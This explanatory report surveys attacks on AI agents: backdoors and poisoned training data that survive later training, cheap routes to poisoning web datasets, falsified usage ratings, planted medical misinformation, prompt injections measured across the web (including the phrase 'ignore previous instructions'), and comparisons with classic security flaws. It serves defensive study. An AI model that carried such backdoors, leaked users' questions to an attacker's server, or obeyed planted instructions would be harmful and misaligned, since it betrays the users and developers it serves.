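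The attack's success depended strongly on how the poisoned documents were worded. The rates in the table come from documents that stated the rule in passing, as a software manual or a note on a code change might. When the documents imitated transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger, the rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the file path fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites an imitated response more easily than a stated fact because it never contradicts the fact. A filter that looks for suspicious transcripts would miss the documents that state the rule, which are more effective.

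These results do not show that 250 documents are enough to poison an agent. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker controlled about 100 million tokens. The smallest attack used 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier experiment. After that attack, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from one training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so neither number is precise. But teaching a model a harmful action that persists through realistic training evidently takes much more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish. All three models learned from the same amount of text, so the experiment also can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour.

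### What later training removes

Fine-tuning on clean data weakens many backdoors without eliminating them. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) used 2,500 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in two coding agents, and it initially worked every time. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples reduced the success rate to 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning did not reduce these rates further, and they ended at 44% and 55%. A version of the backdoor designed to persist ended at 81% and 74%.

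Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples in which the model forwards the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time, so a developer would probably not have noticed. The clean reinforcement learning that followed rewarded correct answers, and because the attacker's server returned correct answers, it also rewarded the calls to the server.

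Each of these calls gives the attacker a copy of the user's question. Qwen3-8B made none for the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, but by step 300 it made them on nearly every training question. Haiku 4.5 made them on about 98% of training questions. On questions unlike those in training, the rates were about 20% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Haiku 4.5. An AI auditor searched a sample of Haiku's transcripts for the problem and flagged 22, of which only one was a real case.

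The server's replies could also bias the model toward a brand. After they included a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B mentioned that brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. Haiku 4.5 identified the recommendation as attempted advertising and refused to copy it. But it kept forwarding questions, presumably because a call to a server that returns the right answer doesn't look suspicious.

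The attack works only if the model has internet access during reinforcement learning, the developer uses public training questions, and the attacker's server stays online. It also failed when the starting model had been trained on a smaller share of poisoned examples (2%), so a weak enough backdoor may never grow stronger.

Planted preferences without a trigger have been less durable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, to the pretraining data of small models. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the favoured company won 71.5% of comparisons when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, compared with 52.5% in a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so less than 15% of the effect remained. The smallest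 models kept about 40% of it.

Larger models retained more of the poison in Hu and colleagues' experiment but less in this one. A likely reason is that general conversational training affects how a model compares products but almost never includes a backdoor's trigger. Both experiments used models much smaller than commercial ones, so neither trend is a safe guide to how much larger models would behave.

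### How poison gets into the data

Attackers do not usually have access to a developer's training set, so they have to put text or images where the developer will collect them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two reliable ways to do this. The first works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. People who use the dataset download the images themselves, sometimes years later, when some of the domain names have expired and are for sale. Anyone who buys one can serve any image from the old address. In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

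The second method is a timed edit. Volunteers often reverse vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but AI developers train on copies that the site publishes twice a month. The copying software worked through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict, usually to within about 30 minutes, when it would reach a given page. An attacker who edits the page just before then gets the edit into the permanent copy, even if a volunteer later reverses it on the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although limits on the number of edits would have made that unlikely.

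Carlini and colleagues did not poison any data and found no sign that anyone else had used expired domains this way. After they reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published digital fingerprints of the original images so that downloaders can detect replacements.

Graf and colleagues studied an easier route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random page would reach a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

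- 3.4% of pages accept comments.
- The software that extracts a page's text keeps 71.9% of planted comments.
- 5.5% of the remaining pages pass the filters for language and quality.

Overall, about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries to poison would end up poisoned in the data. Getting 250 poisoned pages in would therefore take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with software that posts comments automatically. The 0.13% figure assumes one openly published set of filters, and it may be too high because the researchers simulated the comments and could not count those that websites' spam protection would have blocked. Advertisements did not work, since their content loads separately and is not in the text that the crawler saves.

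Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and developers collect them more carefully. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy them from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though how practical this is has been less well studied. Relatively few altered examples could do a lot of damage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers altered 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with such requests more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present.

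### Falsified usage data

Some systems keep learning after release from users' ratings or records of what worked, so an attacker can feed them false data by using the product. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked for other users. The attacker sends in false reports that a secure library failed and that a malicious one succeeded. The agent then recommends the malicious library to everyone.

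Suppose a good library has worked in 950 of 1,000 reported uses, or 95%, and a malicious one in 40 of 50, or 80%. The attacker submits 950 false reports of success for the malicious library and 200 false reports of failure for the good one. The malicious library now has 990 successes in 1,000 reports, or 99%, and the good one has 950 in 1,200, or about 79%. An agent designed to pick the library with the better record will now pick the malicious one, even though it calculates both rates correctly.

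In this case the attacker's share of the data does matter. The same 1,150 reports would hardly affect libraries with a million genuine reports each, so new and rarely used libraries are the easiest to promote or discredit. The company can undo this damage more easily than it could remove a backdoor if it keeps the individual reports and can recalculate the totals without the false ones. If it has already fine-tuned a model on the false reports, it faces the same problem as any developer with poisoned training data.

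In a similar example from Zhang and colleagues, a travel agent's ratings come from automated accounts that give five stars only when it picks a fraudulent airline. Both cases are illustrations, and the paper reports no experiment measuring how many false reports a real product would withstand. It recommends checking whether a single customer or account supplies most of the bad results for a tool. An attacker with many accounts could avoid that check, though this would take more resources.

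### Medical misinformation

The best-known test of planting false beliefs in a model concerns medicine, where a wrong answer can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training set. They planted false information about some medical subjects and left others unchanged for comparison. Models trained on even a small amount of this misinformation could endanger patients. AMPLYFI (2025), a company that sells market research software, gives the amount as 0.001% of the training data.

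That is a tiny share, but about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The two results also measure different effects. A backdoored model produces gibberish almost every time the trigger appears in its input, while a model trained on false medical claims gives harmful answers more often than it otherwise would, though perhaps still rarely.

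An attacker probably needs less false data to poison a subject that is rarely written about. Alber and colleagues found that depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common medical terms in The Pile, while the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. A few hundred false articles would be a small fraction of those on blood pressure but could outnumber the genuine ones on an uncommon drug. Most of the medical text in The Pile comes from research papers and their abstracts, which are harder to forge than web pages, but an attacker only has to get false articles into the rest.

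### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles with the help of AI tools, apparently intended for few human readers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), concludes that the network almost certainly exists to influence chatbots. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls this practice "LLM grooming". Audits by NewsGuard and others have found chatbots repeating the network's claims or citing its pages.

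Such an audit can't show by itself that anyone has poisoned a model. A chatbot that searches the web may have retrieved a Pravda article while answering, just as an agent retrieves a planted document from a knowledge base. The developer can prevent that retrieval by blocking the site, but this wouldn't change what a model learned in training.

Critics of the grooming theory offer a lack of reliable sources as a simpler explanation. Pravda often promotes claims so obscure or new that no reputable outlet has written about them, so a search for one of these claims returns little besides Pravda. This seldom happens with questions on well-covered subjects. An audit that tests only the network's own false claims will therefore find more of its influence than ordinary users would encounter.

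DFRLab looked for evidence of poisoned training data in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held 37 of Pravda's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had appeared in one monthly release of roughly two billion pages, they would have made up about 0.002% of it. DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment to argue that such small amounts are dangerous, but the documents in that experiment put gibberish after a trigger phrase that nobody else uses. Pravda's articles have no trigger phrase and cover a war that thousands of other outlets also report on.

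DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from Pravda. It used Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab instead tested an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. Given the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, which shows that text can be in the archive without leaving a detectable trace in a model. Completing an article from its first sentence also doesn't show that a model would assert the article's claims when a user asks about them.

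The explanation based on missing sources fits the evidence better for chatbots that search the web, and no published test has yet shown that Pravda changed a model's answers through training. But both explanations could be true. DFRLab itself attributes the danger of the laboratory story partly to the lack of non-Russian reporting on it, and on a subject with few reliable sources, a small amount of planted text would also have the least competition in training.

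There is better evidence for the influence of state media that publish openly and on a far larger scale. Research described by Princeton SPIA (2026) found that the Chinese government's influence on training data was clearest in Chinese. The same phrases recur in newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary text, and a model then repeats them without the source. The study's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, describes a direct test in which the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B on articles scripted by the state, other state-controlled news or general web text, and compared how favourable its answers became. A government that controls much of what is published in a language can supply a large share of the text from which any model learns that language, so it doesn't need a hidden trigger or a few well-placed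 documents.

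## How do these attacks differ from conventional cyberattacks?

A conventional cyberattack gets past a rule that a computer system enforces, such as a password check or a limit on what a program may do. A representation attack can succeed even when every such rule works, because the agent has permission both to read the false record and to take the harmful action. This makes the attack harder to recognize afterwards and to fix. Much of the problem is not new, however, since security engineers have dealt with misled programs and forged records for decades.

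### Four attacks on the same database

An attacker who wants to delete records from the online shop's database could steal an engineer's password and log in. They could also use a memory-corruption exploit, which sends a program more data than it has reserved space for. Rutgers University explains that a program that copies data without checking its size may overwrite control information, which an attacker can use to make the program run their own code. Another option is SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database query through an input such as a search form. In a representation attack, the attacker plants a false diagnosis that leads the shop's own maintenance agent to delete the records.

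| | Stolen credentials | Memory corruption | SQL injection | Representation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What breaks | The link between an account and its owner | A program's control of its own memory | The separation of a query from the data in it | The match between a record and the world, or between a text and its supposed source or role |
| Access the attacker needs | A password, key or login token | A way to send input to the flawed program | A form or web address whose contents reach a query | A way to write something the agent will read; for some attacks, write access to its storage |
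| Whose permissions do the harm | The account owner's | The flawed program's | The website's | The agent's |
| Evidence left behind | Logins at odd times or from odd places | Crashes and unfamiliar code | Malformed text in the web logs | The false record, if it still exists, and a series of ordinary actions |
| Repair | Cancel the password or key | Correct the code | Keep data out of the command | Delete the false record, close its route in and limit the agent; retrain if the falsehood is in the weights |

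All four attacks use someone else's permissions, but representation attacks differ in who works out the harmful action. An intruder with a password types each command, and the text of an SQL injection contains the command. An agent that accepts a false diagnosis works out many of the details itself, as the agent did in the AIOpsDoom experiments. The attacker therefore needs less technical skill. *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino) points out that carefully written ordinary language can replace expertise in developing exploits. The attacker also has less control, because the same planted text may mislead an agent in one run and fail in the next, whereas an SQL injection that works on a form today will usually work tomorrow.

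A crashed program or a login from an unfamiliar country suggests trouble in itself, whereas a restart by a maintenance agent is routine. To learn that the restart was part of an attack, an investigator has to find the record that prompted it and discover that the record was false.

Patches also tend to cover less than they do for conventional attacks. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code. A developer copied a code repository, asked the agent for help and approved its suggestion to install some missing packages. Planted text then reached the agent's lasting memory and its hooks, scripts that run automatically during its work. Through the memory, the text also reached the system prompt, which holds the agent's most trusted instructions.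 The text could influence the agent in other projects and after a reboot.

Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the system prompt. OWASP considers this the right fix for the path that Cisco found, but other agents may still trust their memories, summaries and settings files without checking them. Programmers also patch memory-corruption flaws one at a time, but they can eliminate nearly all of them by writing software in languages that prevent such errors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre urges manufacturers to publish plans for doing so. SQL injection also has a general fix.

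### Why SQL injection has a cure

Suppose the shop lets customers look up their orders by email address. When Ann enters hers, the website inserts it into a command in SQL, the language of most databases:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'ann@example.com'`

If a visitor enters `' OR 'a' = 'a` instead, the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR 'a' = 'a'`

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the email address, so the database treats what follows as part of the command. The condition that "a" equals "a" is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders.

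A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the data separately. The website first sends the command with a placeholder:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command before it uses the visitor's text. It then searches for a customer whose address is literally `' OR 'a' = 'a` and finds none. Nothing the visitor types can change the command, because the database treats any text in the placeholder as data.

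A language model has no such placeholder. It receives one sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and calculates the probability of each possible next token:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A language model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's log entry in the same sequence, along with the markers that indicate which is which. Training can make the model much less likely to obey text that follows a "tool output" marker, but the model may still obey it. By contrast, a database that receives a visitor's input through a parameterized query has no mechanism for executing that input as a command.

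Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would stop only one of the three effects of a false entry. Escaping prevents forged labels of origin in conventional software, but it doesn't reliably stop them from misleading a language model. No structural defence stops false facts in either kind of system, so the comparison with SQL injection doesn't help with them. A parameterised query doesn't check whether data is true, so if a customer enters someone else's address, the database will store it as entered.

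### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. In one example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score job applications, and the model approves a CV because the candidate hid a sentence in it telling the model to do so. This looks like SQL injection because data has acted as a command, but the model only predicts the next token.

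Detectors, training that gives priority to instructions, and markings around outside text all try to add a distinction that language models lack. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system whose permissions an outsider can always find some way to misuse. Developers should use ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgment to limit what the model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

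He recommends that a model processing someone's text have only that person's privileges, a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant that summarizes strangers' emails could not send files. The rule is harder to apply to the shop's maintenance agent. Once the agent had read a log entry containing a visitor's text, it would have only a visitor's privileges and could not restart anything.

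The NCSC's argument is about what developers can guarantee, so the falling success rates for instruction injection don't refute it. A success rate of one in 35 would be a great improvement for a spam filter but would be alarming for a database, especially since attackers can try repeatedly. Their failed attempts may be visible, however. David C advises companies to record the model's full input and output and to investigate failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right.

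Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had adopted the fix. They became rare only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and the NCSC fears a similar wave of breaches, this time without a complete fix.

### Authentic records that are false

In computer security, "integrity" usually means that nobody has altered data without permission. Engineers check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the data changes. A digital signature also shows whose key was used to sign the data, but neither check tests whether the data is true.

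Suppose the shop's web server signs every log entry. A visitor requests a page whose address contains a false diagnosis of a database fault, and the server records and signs the request. When the maintenance agent reads the entry a month later, the valid signature proves that the server wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. The entry is also accurate, because the visitor did request that address. But the agent mistakes the visitor's words for the server's own diagnosis.

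Other false records can pass the same checks. An employee with editing rights can put the wrong memory limit in the operations manual. A working thermometer will report a high temperature for the whole server room if someone holds a heat source against it. Software that signs every note in the agent's memory will also sign one based on a false web page. Old readings like those Stuxnet replayed would pass too, unless each signed reading included the time.

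Piccardo and colleagues describe the same gap in the protocols that connect agents. If an attacker takes over a server that supplies documents through MCP, the attacker's false documents arrive through an authorized channel and in the correct format. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents delegate tasks to one another, checks the identity of the agent making a request, but not why the agent is making it or whether it fits the agent's role. An agent that has accepted a falsehood can therefore pass the identity check and send the falsehood to other agents.

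Digital signatures still prevent many attacks. They would expose a comment forged in a maintainer's name, a counterfeit navigation signal or a memory file edited by an intruder, provided the receiving software checks them and the attacker doesn't have the key. But to judge whether an authentic record is true, an agent needs other evidence, such as an independent measurement or a reason to believe the writer knew the facts.

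### Integrity and the OODA loop

Schneier and Raghavan argue on the blog Schneier on Security that integrity is the central problem of AI agents. Their argument uses the OODA loop, in which a decision-maker repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force developed the idea for fighter pilots, who gained an advantage by completing the loop faster than their opponents, which is usually called "getting inside" an adversary's loop.

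An adversary can get inside an AI agent's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting by supplying what the agent observes. Spoofed sensors and injected prompts affect observation. Poisoned training data and manipulated context affect orientation, the stage at which the agent interprets what it has observed. Tampering with fine-tuning can corrupt its decisions, and false tool descriptions can turn a chosen action into a different one. A faster loop is more vulnerable because it leaves less time for checks. Developers can't simply block outside content, because an agent that searches the web is useful only if it can read what strangers have written.

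Engineers learned to keep systems available despite failures by running several copies, and to keep data confidential by encrypting it. Schneier and Raghavan argue that security now requires what they call "semantic integrity", which would cover the interpretation of data as well as the data itself. They doubt that current designs allow this, and argue that an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security.

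The trade-off fits some of the evidence. In Choi and colleagues' tests, strict data flow tracking stopped every data injection but left the agent unable to complete most ordinary tasks. Other claims in the essay are too sweeping. It says that every proposed solution creates new ways to inject text, but random identifiers blocked the imitation buttons on web pages without giving attackers a new route. It also says that each phase of training compounds earlier damage, but clean fine-tuning removed most of one planted brand preference. Finally, the essay contrasts text, which "can claim anything", with the radar signals that Boyd's pilots relied on, although spoofed ships show that physical signals can be forged too.

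A reader replying on Schneier on Security challenged the premise that reliable systems need reliable foundations. People are unreliable, but shops and hospitals built on people mostly work. The essay's example of running several copies supports the objection, since one copy can fail without the system failing. For an agent, the equivalent would be several sources that an attacker can't falsify all at once.

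### The confused deputy

Many security engineers would say that these attacks are not new. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) supports that view with an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records.

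The user did not have permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the error to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permission to write the debugging output and its own permission to write statistics, but no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

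Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the output file. The user had no capability for the billing file, so they could not have chosen it as the output file.

An agent that acts for its owner while reading a stranger's text is in much the same position as the compiler. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose GitHub access token leaks to an agent with fewer privileges. An attacker then sends a request that makes that agent use the token to publish or delete a private repository. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues that capabilities are already a powerful answer to such problems. If the shop's agent can only restart the checkout service, no log entry can make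 it delete the database, whichever model it uses and however persuasive the entry is.

Knowledge-base attacks resemble cache poisoning, an older attack on the internet's name servers. These servers translate names like example.com into numerical addresses and temporarily store the answers. An attacker who gets a false answer into that store can send everyone who relies on the server to the wrong machine. Fraud that uses false records is older still. A clerk who pays a forged invoice has permission to make payments and believes that this one is due. Companies assume that clerks can be deceived, so they limit the size of payments, require a second signature, telephone the supplier on a number they already have and check the stock against the records.

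This strong objection undermines any claim that agents make established security methods obsolete. MITRE, a non-profit research organization that catalogues attacks on computer systems, takes a similar position in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), which says that traditional models "remain essential", although they don't fully capture the new routes of attack.

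### What the older ideas leave unsolved

Capabilities prevent a program from using the wrong authority, but they don't prevent a deceived agent from misusing authority it is meant to have. If the shop's agent is responsible for setting the database's memory limit and follows a manual that gives a false value, it is still using the owner's permission for the owner's purpose. No division of permissions can block this change and still allow a correct one. Least privilege limits the damage to the settings that the agent is allowed to change, but a maintenance agent may control enough of them to stop the shop from working.

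The agent also can't reliably identify which text led to an action. A programmer could specify which capability Hardy's compiler should use for each file because each file had a fixed purpose, but a language model chooses an action based on everything in its context. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates protection from confused deputies to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that untrusted input must not influence trusted results. If that standard were applied strictly to an agent, every action would be suspect once the agent had read untrusted text, since any token in the context can affect the output.

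The remedy for cache poisoning does not work well against these attacks either. A domain's owner can sign its address records, and a valid signature is enough to show that a record is correct because the owner decides which address belongs to the name. No one has similar authority to decide the cause of a slow checkout. A supplier can sign a claim that its software isn't responsible, but the claim may still be wrong.

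These attacks differ from fraud mostly in degree, but the differences are large. A swindler can't practise on an exact copy of the clerk, but an attacker can test thousands of messages on the same model that a company uses. Tenet did this on a smaller scale with an AI session that played its target. The attacker can then send the successful message to every company with a similar set-up. A clerk who receives three strange invoices may also become suspicious of the fourth, while a model starts each session with no memory of earlier attempts unless its software provides it.

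Even poisoned weights have a partial precedent. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to other programs and to new copies of itself, although its source code looked clean. Schneier and Raghavan compare AI agents to this attack. But Thompson's backdoor consisted of specific instructions that an engineer could delete after finding them, while a false belief in a language model has no such separate part to remove.

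### How far security catalogues have adapted

Companies often use shared catalogues of threats to decide what to test and protect, and these catalogues now include several kinds of representation attack. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. Entry ASI06, on memory and context poisoning, covers false material in an agent's memory, its context and the collections it searches. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, illustrates this entry with an attack on Gemini in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and affected its answers weeks later.

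ASI06 leaves out much of the subject. Other entries cover hidden instructions in documents (ASI01, on hijacked goals) and forged messages between agents (ASI07). Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI08, on cascading failures, with a false security alert that leads a chain of defensive agents to shut down a healthy network. None of the ten entries deals specifically with sensor readings.

OWASP also has an older list of risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition, which includes data and model poisoning and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. According to OWASP (2026), the new edition links its risks to the agentic list and to the catalogues of MITRE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

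MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, describes attackers' methods in more detail. Its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the technique as manipulating a model's context to change an agent's behaviour persistently, and distinguishes poisoning the agent's memory from poisoning a conversation thread. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE to add this and 13 other techniques and sub-techniques for agents. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's Secure AI project finished a phase of research with the April 2026 update and is continuing. They say it has contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

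*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as covering poisoned training data, indirect prompt injection and corrupted knowledge bases. The paper also scores 16 security frameworks, including those from OWASP, MITRE and NIST, against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. For each threat, a framework received 1 point for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance and 3 for a direct and specific remedy.

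OWASP's agentic guidance came first, scoring at least 2 points on 65.3% of the threats, compared with 52.8% for MITRE ATLAS and 48.7% for NIST's risk management framework. But it scored 3 points on only 28 of the 193 threats (14.5%). Memory poisoning was the best covered of the nine categories, but it averaged only 1.58 across all the frameworks. Non-determinism, the tendency of a model to respond differently to the same input, was the worst covered, with an average of 1.23.

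The paper's results contradict its summary, which says that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. OWASP's guidance averaged 2.12 points on memory poisoning, which is possible only if more than half of those threats scored at least 2.

The percentages also depend on an unusual list of threats. Nguyen and colleagues had an AI model generate about 1,700 candidates, which a single certified professional checked in the first review. Many concern managing graphics chips or cloud servers, so a framework could lose points without missing any representation attack. They describe the spring 2025 edition of ATLAS, which predates many of the agent techniques, so ATLAS's score may be too low. The scores measure only how fully a document addresses a threat, so a company could follow the highest-scoring advice without knowing how many attacks it would stop.

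## How often do these attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Planted text meant to mislead AI systems is easy to find on the public web, but few cases of damage have been confirmed. Nobody has a reliable count of successful attacks, and most published figures are counts of planted instructions or security alerts. An instruction does harm only if an agent reads it, follows it and has enough access to cause damage, and few sources document all three steps.

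The table separates four grades of evidence by what each can show.

| Evidence | Example | About frequency | About harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack seen in use | Companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories | A minimum number of attempts | Real harm, if someone traced the outcome |
| Flaw demonstrated in a real product | GhostJacking | Sometimes the number of exposed users, but not how often attackers exploit the flaw | What an attacker could have done before a fix |
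| Laboratory test | AIOpsDoom | How often an attack works under chosen conditions | Damage to a simulated system |
| Scenario | An invented company that buys the wrong software on a poisoned assistant's advice | Nothing | What might go wrong |

Researchers often demonstrate flaws in real products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome and an agent's memory. The frequency of such results reflects how many researchers are looking for flaws, and it doesn't show whether criminals are using the same ones.

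### AI Recommendation Poisoning

In February 2026, Microsoft described a marketing practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company in later conversations, as the assistant that ordered Brand X did.

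This text reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so protections that mark web pages and emails as untrusted don't apply to it. A careful user could still notice the extra instruction in the link's address or in the assistant's input box.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a software package that adds these buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

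These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone received different advice as a result. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Pulipaka and colleagues' laboratory tests suggest that a saved preference would often affect an assistant's advice.

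The count of companies is probably too low, since the researchers looked only at links in emails and most such buttons are on web pages. The evidence of harm is much weaker. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance chief whose company commits millions to a cloud supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice. It then says "This isn't a thought experiment", but only the prompts were real.

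### Hidden instructions on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of planted instructions. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. They found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, and the researchers removed them through a partly manual review.

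The researchers confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or one in 87,000. The study's headline figure of 15,387 instructions includes about 3,300 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched those services for the same phrases, so the extra results are useful for studying what the instructions contain but not for estimating how common they are.

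Few of the instructions resemble the attacks in earlier sections, where a stranger plants text on someone else's site. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions, and people who supply content such as job advertisements wrote another 17.6%. Users wrote the remaining 1.8%, or 220 instructions, in comments and other posts.

The next table shows the apparent purposes of all 15,387 instructions. Some instructions had more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

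| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
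| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many website owners were evidently trying to keep AI companies from copying their pages. The most common instruction told the model to return random numbers. Destructive commands, such as one to delete a database table, appeared 157 times. About 70% of the instructions were in places browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers a server sends with each page.

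Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive and found that 65.8% of the archived pages already contained an instruction a year earlier. This figure can't be used to estimate how long a typical instruction lasts, because the sample leaves out any that appeared and disappeared before October 2025.

To estimate the effect, the researchers took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removed the signs that the instruction was hidden. Commercial models such as GPT followed the instruction in five of 800 trials. Failed trials explain some of the low rates. About a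 quarter of the trials with the full server response failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

These rates apply only to summaries, because the models had no tools to misuse. The rates also come from crude instructions. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and nearly all openly tell the model to abandon its task, a tactic that developers have trained models to resist. An attacker who tailors the text to one company's agent can expect to succeed more often.

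The number of instructions found is a minimum, because the search could not find unfamiliar wording, most text in other languages, pages behind a login or text that a site shows only to AI visitors. It also could not find false facts or forged labels of origin, since these need none of the listed phrases. The number may be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in Common Crawl in February 2026 than in November 2025.

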